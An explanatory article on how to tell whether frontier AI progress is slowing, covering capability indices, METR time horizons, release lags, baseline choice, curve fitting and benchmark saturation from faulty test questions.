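# How to tell whether frontier AI progress is slowing: benchmark curves, internal and public results, release lags and the mix of releases

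## What a slowing trend would be, and what counts as evidence of one

The AI frontier at a given date is the highest capability that any model has reached by then, and frontier progress is the rise in that level over time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), train the most capable models. People disagree sharply about how fast the frontier is advancing. Around the end of 2024, a series of articles claimed that AI progress had stalled. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, concluded after an eleven-week investigation that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

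Capability has no natural unit, so claims about whether progress is slowing rely on indirect evidence: test scores, results from models the public cannot use, the delay between finishing a model and releasing it, and the kinds of models companies choose to sell.

### Level and rate

The level of capability is what the best model can do at a given date, and the rate of progress is how fast that level rises. Progress is slowing when the rate falls, which is easy to miss because the level keeps rising.

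Epoch AI, a research institute, rates models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and finds that the frontier has climbed by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on its release in August 2025. If the trend continued from there, the best model a year later would score about 164. If the rate fell by half, it would score about 157, and if progress stopped, the record would stay at 150. A score of 157 would still be a new record, so a new record rules out a halt but not a slowdown.

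Whether a trend is intact depends on the scale used to measure it. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It grows by doubling, so the trend is intact as long as the doubling time stays constant. Suppose the horizon grows from one hour to eight in a year, doubling every four months, and then from eight hours to 32 the next year, doubling every six. The trend has slowed, even though the horizon grew by 24 hours in the second year and only seven in the first. The estimated rate can also change when the test changes. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, and *METR Time Horizons* reports that a 2026 edition with new tasks confirmed a much faster pace for models since 2024.

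METR's finding about Anthropic is also a claim about the rate of progress. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company's benchmark progress over the past year matched its progress between October 2023 and October 2025. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate, in either direction, rather than a single model above or below the trend line.

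### What the tests measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In an agentic benchmark, the model uses tools over many steps to complete a task, such as repairing software. The score depends on both the model and its harness, which is the software around the model during the test, including its tools, memory handling, retries and budget. A better harness can raise the score even if the model is unchanged.

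Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates better models from worse ones. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined how Anthropic had judged, in its February 2026 risk report, whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of the company's junior researchers. Models had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Scores on the saturated tests would have levelled off whether or not the models were improving.

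Epoch's ECI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, which makes it less prone to saturation than a single test. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, for its models, including unreleased ones. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains that Anthropic uses private benchmarks as well as public ones, so its scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he couldn't get a clear explanation of why the two indices differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's includes more agentic and coding tasks, while mathematics drives more of Epoch's at the high end. If he is right, growth in one index could slow while growth in the other did not, even if both were calculated correctly.

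Results from one measure of a single model can support both the view that progress is accelerating and doubts about it. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5, the model's time horizon at 50% success was about 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest on record at that point. At 80% success it was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

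It also matters who made the measurement. An internal result is a measurement that a developer makes itself, often on an unreleased model or with a private test. A public evaluation is a measurement that outsiders can make or check on a model they can use.

### From the end of training to everyday use

People outside an AI company usually see its models late. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that most research happens inside the frontier companies, which makes its pace hard for others to judge.

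A model's release lag is the time from the end of its training until it is generally available. Outsiders normally have to guess when training ended, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the model codenamed Model 2 in METR's study finished training in July 2026, and that Models 3 and 4 finished by October. All three were still unreleased when METR published its study on 5 November.

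A developer's internal tests may give it information about the trend that the public lacks. In this case, adding unreleased models made a one-off jump a less natural description of the data, but had less effect on the estimated acceleration. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could defend an unchanged rate, apart from a single jump at the model Mythos. He argues that this reading fails once the unreleased models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's technical card for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times the earlier rate, while METR's figure on the AECI is 1.9 because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two estimates are quite compatible.

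The developer's staff may use a new model for months before anyone else does, and the company may never sell it. METR's material includes an unreleased model from 2022, so the practice is not new. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the leading company deliberately sells products only slightly better than its competitors' and keeps its best models secret. The public would see only small improvements and might well conclude that progress had slowed.

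Developers choose when to announce and release a model and which scores to publish, and these choices can distort the apparent trend. A favourable choice of tests or a more generous harness can hide a real slowdown. A growing delay between training and release can make progress appear to slow when it has not. Suppose the internal frontier rises by 14 points a year and every model reaches the public three months after training. The public frontier is then 3.5 points lower but rises just as fast. If the delay grows from three months to nine over the course of a year, the public sees only six months of progress in that year, or seven points. The rate of progress appears to have halved, although it has not changed inside the company. A shrinking delay can hide a real slowdown for as long as it keeps shrinking.

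Releases also reveal the release mix, which is the share of new models that raise the frontier rather than offer existing capability more cheaply or faster. A period of cheap models may mean that a company has run out of improvements, but it may equally mean that customers wanted lower prices and the company has a stronger model it hasn't released. Conversely, a company can put all its resources into one expensive flagship and set a record even though the underlying trend is slowing.

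Most outsiders can test a model only after its release, and their results supply the points on public benchmark curves. Saturated tests flatten these curves even while models keep improving. Better harnesses, or test questions that have leaked into training data, make scores rise more than the models themselves have improved.

Adoption comes last and is the weakest evidence about the frontier. Habit, regulation and vested interests slow firms' uptake of new tools, so usage can be low even when progress is rapid. Usage can also keep growing for years after capabilities stop improving, as people find new uses for the models they already have.

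### When an observation counts as evidence

An observation helps to decide between a slowing trend and an intact one only if it is markedly likelier under one than under the other. It is not enough that a slowdown would explain it. Written as odds, the rule is:

odds of slowing after the observation = odds before × (probability of the observation if the trend is slowing ÷ probability if it is intact)

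The fraction is the likelihood ratio. When it is close to 1 the observation should change nobody's mind much, however striking it seems.

A disappointing launch is usually weak evidence of a slowdown, with a ratio not far above 1. In Epoch's data, thirteen models set a new overall record on the ECI between September 2024 and June 2026, while more than a hundred other releases did not. Most launches don't set a record even when the frontier is rising steadily. Flagship models deserve more attention, but they can mislead too. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 13 November 2025, and it scored 149.6, slightly below the 150 of GPT-5 from August. The record was then 150.3, so the frontier had gained 0.3 points in 98 days, when a rate of 14 points a year implied almost four. Five days later Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1. By 11 December GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 155.1, slightly above the trend,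 so a reader who had declared a slowdown in mid-November would have been wrong within a month.

A stall on several unsaturated tests at once is a much better signal. Saturation cannot explain flat scores on tests that still have room at the top, and if the tests cover different skills, a quirk in one cannot explain the flat scores on the others. The stall also has to last longer than the ordinary wait for a new record, which in Epoch's series reached 104 days between December 2024 and March 2025.

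An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A reader starts out 30% confident that the trend is slowing. If a disappointing flagship has a 60% chance of appearing under a slowing trend and a 40% chance under an intact one, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and seeing one raises the reader's confidence to about 39%. If a joint stall has a 40% chance under a slowing trend and a 4% chance under an intact one, the ratio is 10, and seeing one raises that initial 30% to about 81%.

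Multiplying the likelihood ratios of four flat tests would overstate the evidence, because the results are not independent. If one company holds back one strong model, every public curve goes flat together. A joint stall is therefore strong evidence that the public frontier has slowed but weaker evidence that the internal one has, unless several developers stall at the same time or internal results also show a stall.

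The same caution applies to apparent leaps. Forecasting AI Futures estimated that Claude Mythos Preview represented at least half a year's normal progress at Anthropic in two months. But Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* found that the model's score on CTI-REALM-50, an unsaturated Microsoft benchmark of cyber skills, was almost exactly what the existing trend line predicted. One test in one field does not refute the broader jump. Still, comparing a model with a trend line on an unsaturated test is the right kind of check, and a sceptic's case would be stronger if several such comparisons came out low.

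### Published lists of indicators

Two lists of indicators are useful here, although both aim to detect the approach of transformative AI rather than a slowdown itself. The older one is in *Are we on the brink of AGI?* (2025), where the blogger Steve Newman describes a slow and a fast path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and asks how they would differ along the way. He defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity.

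His slow path is not a halt. On it, reasoning models (those that work through a problem at length before answering) go on producing impressive benchmark results, but the gains stay within tidy problems that have clear right answers. Rising scores on mathematics and coding tests therefore fit both of his paths and cannot tell them apart. So most of his indicators lie elsewhere:

- reasoning gains that spread to tasks without a clear right answer
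- agents that work for hours in open settings and resist trickery
- real use on long tasks, and by people beyond the early adopters
- a larger model that advances on many fronts at once
- data-centre spending that keeps growing geometrically
- about one breakthrough a year on the scale of reasoning models

On the fast path he expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. Spending is a weaker test of a slowdown, because companies commit to buildings years ahead and can keep spending long after returns have fallen. A failure of reasoning gains to spread would be more telling, though it is harder to measure. Newman thought the most important question was how far AI was speeding up AI research itself, and doubted that anyone outside the companies would be able to see the answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October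 2026* (2026) gives a partial view. It covers one company, and it discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The other list comes from *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It summarises an interview with Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. Cotra objects that benchmarks are cleaner than real work and that models reach the maximum scores on them. She would rather track productivity, above all inside the AI companies. She suggests measuring the share of changes to a company's code that AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed, which is more informative than the share it has mostly written. She would also track how much decision-making authority companies give AI systems in practice. She wants more randomised trials because the existing ones conflict. METR's 2025 trial found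 that AI slowed experienced developers down, while a later trial suggested the opposite but had methodological problems. She also values the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which 100 to 200 experts and experienced forecasters make dated predictions that anyone can later check.

Productivity gains can be misleading as evidence of how fast frontier AI is progressing. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster, while METR estimated a speed-up of about two times for the company's progress. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because making one person's work faster does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

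The most useful item on Cotra's list for judging whether progress is slowing is probably her proposal that companies publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed calendar, such as every three months, whether or not they have anything to launch. Flat scores over a quarter would then be hard to attribute to a delayed release. Companies would still have to use the same tests and harness each time, and choose tests their models had not already saturated.

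## Choosing a baseline and testing for a change in the rate

Anyone who claims that progress has slowed is comparing a recent rate with an earlier one. The comparison requires choosing a measure and its scale, a starting date for the earlier period, a set of models to count and a statistical test. Two careful people can choose differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same models.

### The measure

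Most of the trend analyses discussed here use either the ECI or METR's time horizon. Both rely on item response theory, the statistical method behind standardised exams, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the right and wrong answers.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. In an exam, the theory gives the probability that a student answers one question correctly. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as the item, because many benchmarks publish only average scores. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b is:

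score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its discrimination, meaning how steeply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the discrimination is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, two units above scores 88%, and three units above scores 95%. The step from 88% to 95% adds only seven percentage points, but it takes the same gain in capability as the step from 50% to 73%.

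The fit uses only benchmark scores, and finds the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce them. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark, because a model tested on both an old benchmark and a new one links the two. The fit doesn't use release dates, so a straight-line rise in the frontier over time is a finding rather than an assumption. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

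A single score per model hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that recent Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so the choice of benchmarks affects which model leads and by how much. Scores also shift as new results come in. In Epoch AI's data to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. In the September 2026 data, they score 153.1 and 153.3, which reverses their order. Anyone fitting a trend should take all the scores from one edition of the data.

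METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to show how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then finding the task length at which that chance is 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the current suite as 228 software tasks, typically with about four timed human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead. A time horizon is easier to interpret than an ECI score, but it covers only software work.

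The two measures agree fairly well where they overlap. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with the logarithm of the time horizon and found an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, or roughly 13 points on the ECI's. By their conversion, that corresponds to a time horizon that doubles about every four months.

### The scale

That conversion means a straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve in hours can describe the same progress, even though the first looks steady and the second explosive. There may be no answer to which graph shows how capability is really growing, because no single scale is the correct one for measuring it.

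Test scores can be used to rank models reasonably well, but not to measure how much better one model is than another. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness has the same limitation. It ranks minerals by which scratches which, and the step from 9 to 10 is far larger than the step from 8 to 9. On the ECI, the spacing between models depends on the logistic function in the formula. A different S-shaped function might fit the benchmark scores about as well and put the models in nearly the same order, but with different gaps between them. If the new function stretched the upper part of the scale, a steady trend would become an acceleration, and if it compressed that part, the trend would become a slowdown.

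Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to fit a curve relating how long tasks take humans to how hard they are for AI. They let the curve take any rising shape instead of assuming a straight line on the logarithmic scale. The best fit was close to straight overall but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in that range were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

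Their results don't refute METR's trend, and they say explicitly that they aren't challenging the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's underlying ability and rescaled it, the points almost coincided with estimates made by a method close to METR's own. The chart may therefore show ability well even where the labels in minutes are inaccurate. The relationship between time and difficulty is more of a worry for future tasks, because they see no reason in advance why it should stay the same for tasks longer than the present ones, which run up to about 30 hours. If it changes, the trend in time horizons could bend even if models keep improving at the same rate.

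The claim that "AI progress is slowing" is therefore incomplete until someone names the scale. Even so, a complete halt is a halt on any scale, because relabelling the axis can't produce a new record. Agreement between different tests also helps, though less than it seems, because people design benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and a change in how they design them could distort several scales in the same way.

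### The start date

METR's original 2025 paper put the doubling time of the time horizon at about 207 days, using models from 2019 on. METR's January 2026 table, made with a larger set of tasks, gives different doubling times depending on where the data start. The last column below converts each doubling time into annual growth.

| METR's data | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, models since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
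| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Using new tasks and newer models changed the long-run figure by only 11 days, while moving the start year from 2019 to 2024 cut it by more than half.

Suppose that the next year's models double the time horizon every four months, or about 122 days. That would be a clear slowdown from the rate since 2024, but slightly faster than the rate since 2023 and much faster than the rate since 2019. A headline could accurately report a slowdown or a speedup, depending on the baseline.

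The ECI has the same problem. Epoch AI fits one line to the record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to the reasoning models that set records from September 2024. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. The overall record rose by about 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, an average of 11 points a year. A rise of 10 points a year from now on would be well below the reasoning-model trend, a little below the long-run average and well above the non-reasoning trend.

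A baseline that starts just before a jump is especially likely to mislead. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), reasoning models brought a one-off rise in level as well as a faster trend. A single line drawn through such a jump is steeper than the growth on either side of it, so ordinary growth afterwards looks like a slowdown. A forecast made just before a jump can err in the other direction. Ho and colleagues showed that a forecast made at the start of September 2024, right before the first reasoning models, would have been slightly too low over the following year. They noted that they had deliberately picked the least favourable date.

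The reasoning-era line seems the best default for judging whether progress is slowing now, because it reflects progress under the methods companies currently use, and its two slopes keep the jump from being counted as part of the rate. The long-run average is better for estimating how fast AI has tended to improve across several changes of method.

Whichever baseline people use, they should choose it before they see the results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to do so, though it is concerned with acceleration. AI companies publish capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. The paper criticizes companies for now setting these thresholds ad hoc and often relying on private tests, so that outsiders can't verify whether a model has crossed one. For the threshold on AI that automates AI research, it proposes quantifying AI progress,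 establishing the baseline trend, and then testing whether a new model breaks it.

Choosing a baseline after seeing the results would bring that problem back. A company that wanted to avoid triggering its safeguards could compare a four-month doubling time with a baseline of METR's 89 days and report no acceleration. A commentator who wanted to announce a slowdown would pick the same baseline. Neither could do this if they had committed to a start date beforehand. When a baseline needs revising, for instance because a test turns out to be faulty, it makes sense to publish the verdicts under both the old and new baselines.

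### Which models count

Epoch AI draws its lines through models that set a record on release, 13 in the reasoning era and 10 before it. This follows the definition of the frontier, but it leaves few points, and a model is more likely to count as a record if its measured score happens to be too high.

The alternatives have their own drawbacks. Epoch AI's April 2026 study prepared its data in four ways:

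- record-setting models only
- the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants
- the best score available on each day, which stays flat until a new record
- the same daily series, but with a straight line drawn from each record to the next

Using the numbered releases avoids selecting models by score, but it includes disappointing models that provide little evidence about the frontier. The daily best accounts for long waits between records, which matters when looking for a slowdown. The last version keeps a burst of closely spaced releases from looking like faster progress. The study's main conclusions held in all four versions, so the choice of models probably didn't produce them.

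Sorting the models into two eras also takes some judgement. Epoch AI counts every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, apart from seven named models, and every later model as reasoning. People who have data on unreleased models must also choose whether to include them.

### Testing for a change: Epoch's April 2026 study

The last step is to decide whether a change in the rate explains the data better than a constant rate does. A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler one, so a good fit is weak evidence that the rate changed. Epoch AI therefore judged curves by how well they predicted the results of models that were not used to fit them.

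It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematical ability built from several competition-style and research-level tests, and a measure from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models write machine-learning code with no outside tools and only five attempts to submit a working version.

It fitted eight curves to each of these: a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, a line with a slowly growing logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a finite date.

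The researchers compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. They fitted each curve to the data up to an early cut-off, June 2024 for the ECI, and measured its prediction error on models from the next six months. They then added one observation at a time, refitting and predicting again, until they reached the end of the data. The best curve was the one with the smallest average error. They also removed observations, singly or in blocks, to see whether the best curve changed, and treated any curve that beat it in at least 5% of these trials as a serious alternative.

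The evidence for acceleration was strong on three of the four measures. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best across the three, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so the study couldn't determine a precise rate of growth.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained models for such restricted conditions. It also points out that only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect.

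The three measures that accelerated are mostly about mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, where a model practises and is rewarded for correct results. The researchers warn that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose quality is harder to check. Similarly, if companies run out of gains in mathematics and code, these measures would show a slowdown even if progress in law or management continued unchanged.

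The study set out to test for acceleration, and five of its eight curves can only bend upwards. A sixth is a straight line. Only the pair of lines and the line with one bend could represent a falling rate, and both already have to account for a break in 2024. None of the eight levels off. The study is good evidence that progress sped up after reasoning models arrived, but it was poorly suited to detecting a slowdown that began a year later.

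The date of the break is also less certain than its existence. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon to October 2024. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the ECI date. The fitting method is one likely explanation for that gap. When the two fitted lines must meet at the break, a sudden jump in the data can shift the break earlier, because the second line can only rise gradually to the new level. The same effect could misdate a slowdown that began with a disappointing generation of models.

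### Exponential or sigmoid

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential and then flattens. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts as technically true the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, since every process meets some limit. An epidemic, for example, slows once most people have caught the disease. But the slogan doesn't specify when a curve will flatten, so it can't help anyone decide whether AI progress is slowing this year.

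*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid to the 15 record-setting models in METR's data, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of 19 November 2025. It puts the inflection point, where growth stops getting faster and begins to flatten, at 6 June 2025. METR also fitted a sigmoid in its 2025 paper, but found that the inflection point lay far in the future. The 2026 paper's sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

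Much of the gap between those errors comes from the choice of vertical axis. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the time horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Missing a two-hour horizon by 10% is an error of 12 minutes, and missing a four-minute horizon by 50% is an error of two minutes. Once squared, the first counts 36 times as much as the second. Early models therefore have almost no effect on a fit of this kind, whereas a logarithmic fit would give the 50% miss much more weight. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't fair, since the curves optimise different things, their own curves have more parameters and all the errors come from data used in the fitting. Their stated aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper with nearly the same abstract, goes further in its title, which says that AI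 capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

METR's central estimates exceeded the simple sigmoid's ceiling within three months of the last model in the data. After its inflection point, a sigmoid of this kind is always above half its final height, so the ceiling must be less than twice the level the curve had reached in November 2025. Five days after the last model in the data, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which had a record horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The models in the fit were therefore all below that, which puts the ceiling below about 9 hours 40 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed its task suite and its estimates at that length are very uncertain.

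Ge and colleagues also offered a more elaborate model, which has held up better, mainly because the available data haven't allowed a test of it. It treats a model's time horizon as the product of two abilities, one from the underlying language model and one from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. In their fit, the first passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the second was projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. METR's chart, as Nguyen and Fithian note, ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, shortly before the two forecasts diverge. METR's November 2026 finding of faster progress at Anthropic counts against a plateau, although it concerns one company and uses a different scale.

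The most useful part of the paper by Ge and colleagues is probably a proof that if several technologies multiply together, and each follows a sigmoid that flattens later than the one before, their product grows roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. A smooth exponential can therefore come from a series of methods that each run out. It gives little warning that growth is about to slow, because the curve stays smooth as long as each new method arrives in time. By the same reasoning, evidence that one method is running out, such as making models larger, doesn't show that overall progress is about to stop. That depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming, which Ge and colleagues say METR's data can't settle.

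### How soon a slowdown would show

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method would detect a change. They simulated a world in which the frontier rises steadily until its rate of growth suddenly doubles, for example at the start of 2027. They generated benchmark scores with realistic noise, estimated capabilities from those scores alone, and fitted a line with one bend to the estimates for frontier models. They counted the acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

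With moderate noise, detecting an acceleration took two to three months. Faster accelerations were hardly any quicker to detect, but raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

The method also raises many false alarms. When the simulated rate didn't change, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Even if it caught every real acceleration, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times more likely when the rate had accelerated than when it hadn't changed (1 ÷ 0.38). The authors recommend using the method to flag changes for further investigation. On real data, it found a bend in April 2024 with a ratio of 1.95, just short of the factor of two they required.

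These experiments double, quadruple and octuple the rate. A halving would almost certainly take longer to detect. If the starting rate is 15 ECI points a year, doubling it adds 15 points to the annual gain, while halving it removes only 7.5, so the gap between the old trend and the new one grows half as fast.

A slowdown also yields fewer data points. In Epoch AI's reasoning-era series, the average new record was about 2.2 points above the last. If the steps stay that size, three months at a doubled rate would bring three or four new records, while three months at a halved rate would bring about one, which is too few to estimate a slope. A lack of new records is evidence of a slowdown, but only once it lasts longer than the usual gaps between records. When true gains are small, more models also set records only because their scores came out a little high by chance, which inflates the measured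 frontier.

Suppose ECI growth falls from 15 points a year to 7.5. The frontier then falls behind the old trend by 7.5 ÷ 12 = 0.625 points a month. If the typical error on a model's score is 2 to 2.5 points, the shortfall exceeds it after three to four months. That estimate is optimistic, because the 90% intervals that Epoch AI gives for the record-setting models of 2026 extend about 2.5 to 3.4 points on either side. The shortfall would take four to five and a half months to exceed those margins.

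Models also scatter around the trend, even when their scores are accurate. To allow for this scatter and for errors in the scores, Epoch AI draws a band around its line that should contain the next record-setting model nine times out of ten. The lower edge is 3.0 points below the line in June 2026 and 3.6 points below it in early December. If the rate had halved in June, the slower trend would have reached that edge after nearly six months. Even then, scatter would put about half of the models that followed the slower trend back inside the band, and only one or two new records would have appeared. It would probably take six months to a year to detect a halving from the ECI alone.

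A change in the growth rate of the time horizon takes even longer to detect now that horizons are this long. If a frontier model has a 12-hour horizon today, the frontier in six months would be 12 × 2^(6/4), or about 34 hours, with a four-month doubling time, and 12 × 2^(6/7), or about 22 hours, with a seven-month doubling time. Over a year, the first rate is eightfold growth and the second a little over threefold. Yet METR gave one 2026 model an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and a single measurement that imprecise couldn't be used to distinguish the two rates, because both forecasts fall well inside the interval.

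Even with more time, METR's chart can't show whether the doubling time has gone from four months to seven unless the suite gains longer tasks. The top of METR's interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, so the lower end of an interval of that width, centred on the estimate on a logarithmic scale, would be about two-fifths of the estimate. A forecast with a seven-month doubling time takes more than a year to fall that far behind one with a four-month doubling time. By then the faster forecast would have reached roughly 100 hours, more than three times the length of the longest tasks in the suite. Comparing several models on the same tasks would narrow the uncertainty somewhat, because errors in the tasks affect all the models, but longer tasks would still be needed.

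## Telling a slowing benchmark curve from a test that has run out of room

A saturated test and a real slowdown look the same on a chart. To tell them apart, a reader has to examine the test questions, the budget and the software around the model.

### Why scores bend while ability rises steadily

Statisticians often measure ability on a test in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of answering correctly. At zero logits a model answers correctly half the time, and each additional logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7. Suppose ability rises by one logit per quarter and all the questions are equally hard.

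| Quarter | Ability in logits | Score if every question is sound | Score if 30% of questions are unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | 3% |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 8% |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 19% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 35% |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 51% |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 62% |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 67% |

The models improve at the same pace throughout, but with sound questions the score gains 7, 15 and 23 points in the three quarters up to quarter 4, then 23, 15 and 7 in the next three. Someone who saw only the later gains would think progress was collapsing, and the earlier gains alone might be mistaken for an acceleration.

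The last column shows the same models on a test in which every answer to 30% of the questions is marked wrong. Each score is 70% of the one beside it, and the curve flattens between 60% and 70%. This looks much more like a real slowdown, because the models still seem to have a third of the marks left to gain. Converting the scores back into logits doesn't help if the analyst assumes that 100% is attainable, because ability then appears to rise by 0.98 logits in the second quarter and by only 0.22 in the last. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index also has an upper limit of 100%, so a faulty benchmark could distort the index in this way, though the other benchmarks in it would dilute the error.

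A test's effective ceiling is the highest score a perfect model could get. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the ceiling is about 93% for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, because around 6.5% of its questions contain errors. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. The last gain, of 1.5 points, closed 13% of the remaining gap if the ceiling was 100%, but 31% if it was 93.5%.

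Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that MMLU's lead author helped to write, the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. Anyone relying on MMLU alone would have reported a stall just as scores on another test of academic knowledge began to rise sharply.

### How common faulty questions are

Even benchmarks that experts have checked can contain faults. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems that ask a model to repair real software, and automated tests are used to check each repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

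That figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had selected problems that models failed. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the set. If all the others were sound, the effective ceiling would be near 84%. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in models' training data. A model that has memorised the original solution can pass a flawed test that rejects other correct solutions, so a score above the effective ceiling is a reason to suspect memorisation.

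OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, and found faults in about 30% of its tasks. If those faults made the tasks unsolvable, steady progress would produce a curve like the one in the last column of the table.

Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics, and issued a corrected version in June 2026. If every error had made a problem unanswerable, the highest possible score on the old version would have been 58%, though some errors were surely milder. Such a large correction also means that scores on the two versions can't be compared directly, because the repairs alone can raise them. Only rerunning older models on the new version shows how much of an increase came from better models.

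Faulty scoring can also inflate models' scores. Researchers at METR asked the maintainers of software projects to judge AI-written fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. The benchmark passes some inadequate work as well as failing some correct work. If it often passes inadequate work, scores can keep rising after useful ability has stopped improving.

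### Checks on a flat curve

Researchers should estimate a benchmark's ceiling by inspecting its questions. Otherwise, anyone could explain away a plateau by assuming a ceiling just above it, and no result would count as a slowdown. Experts can work through the questions that every strong model fails, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample lets them estimate how many faults lie among the questions that models pass.

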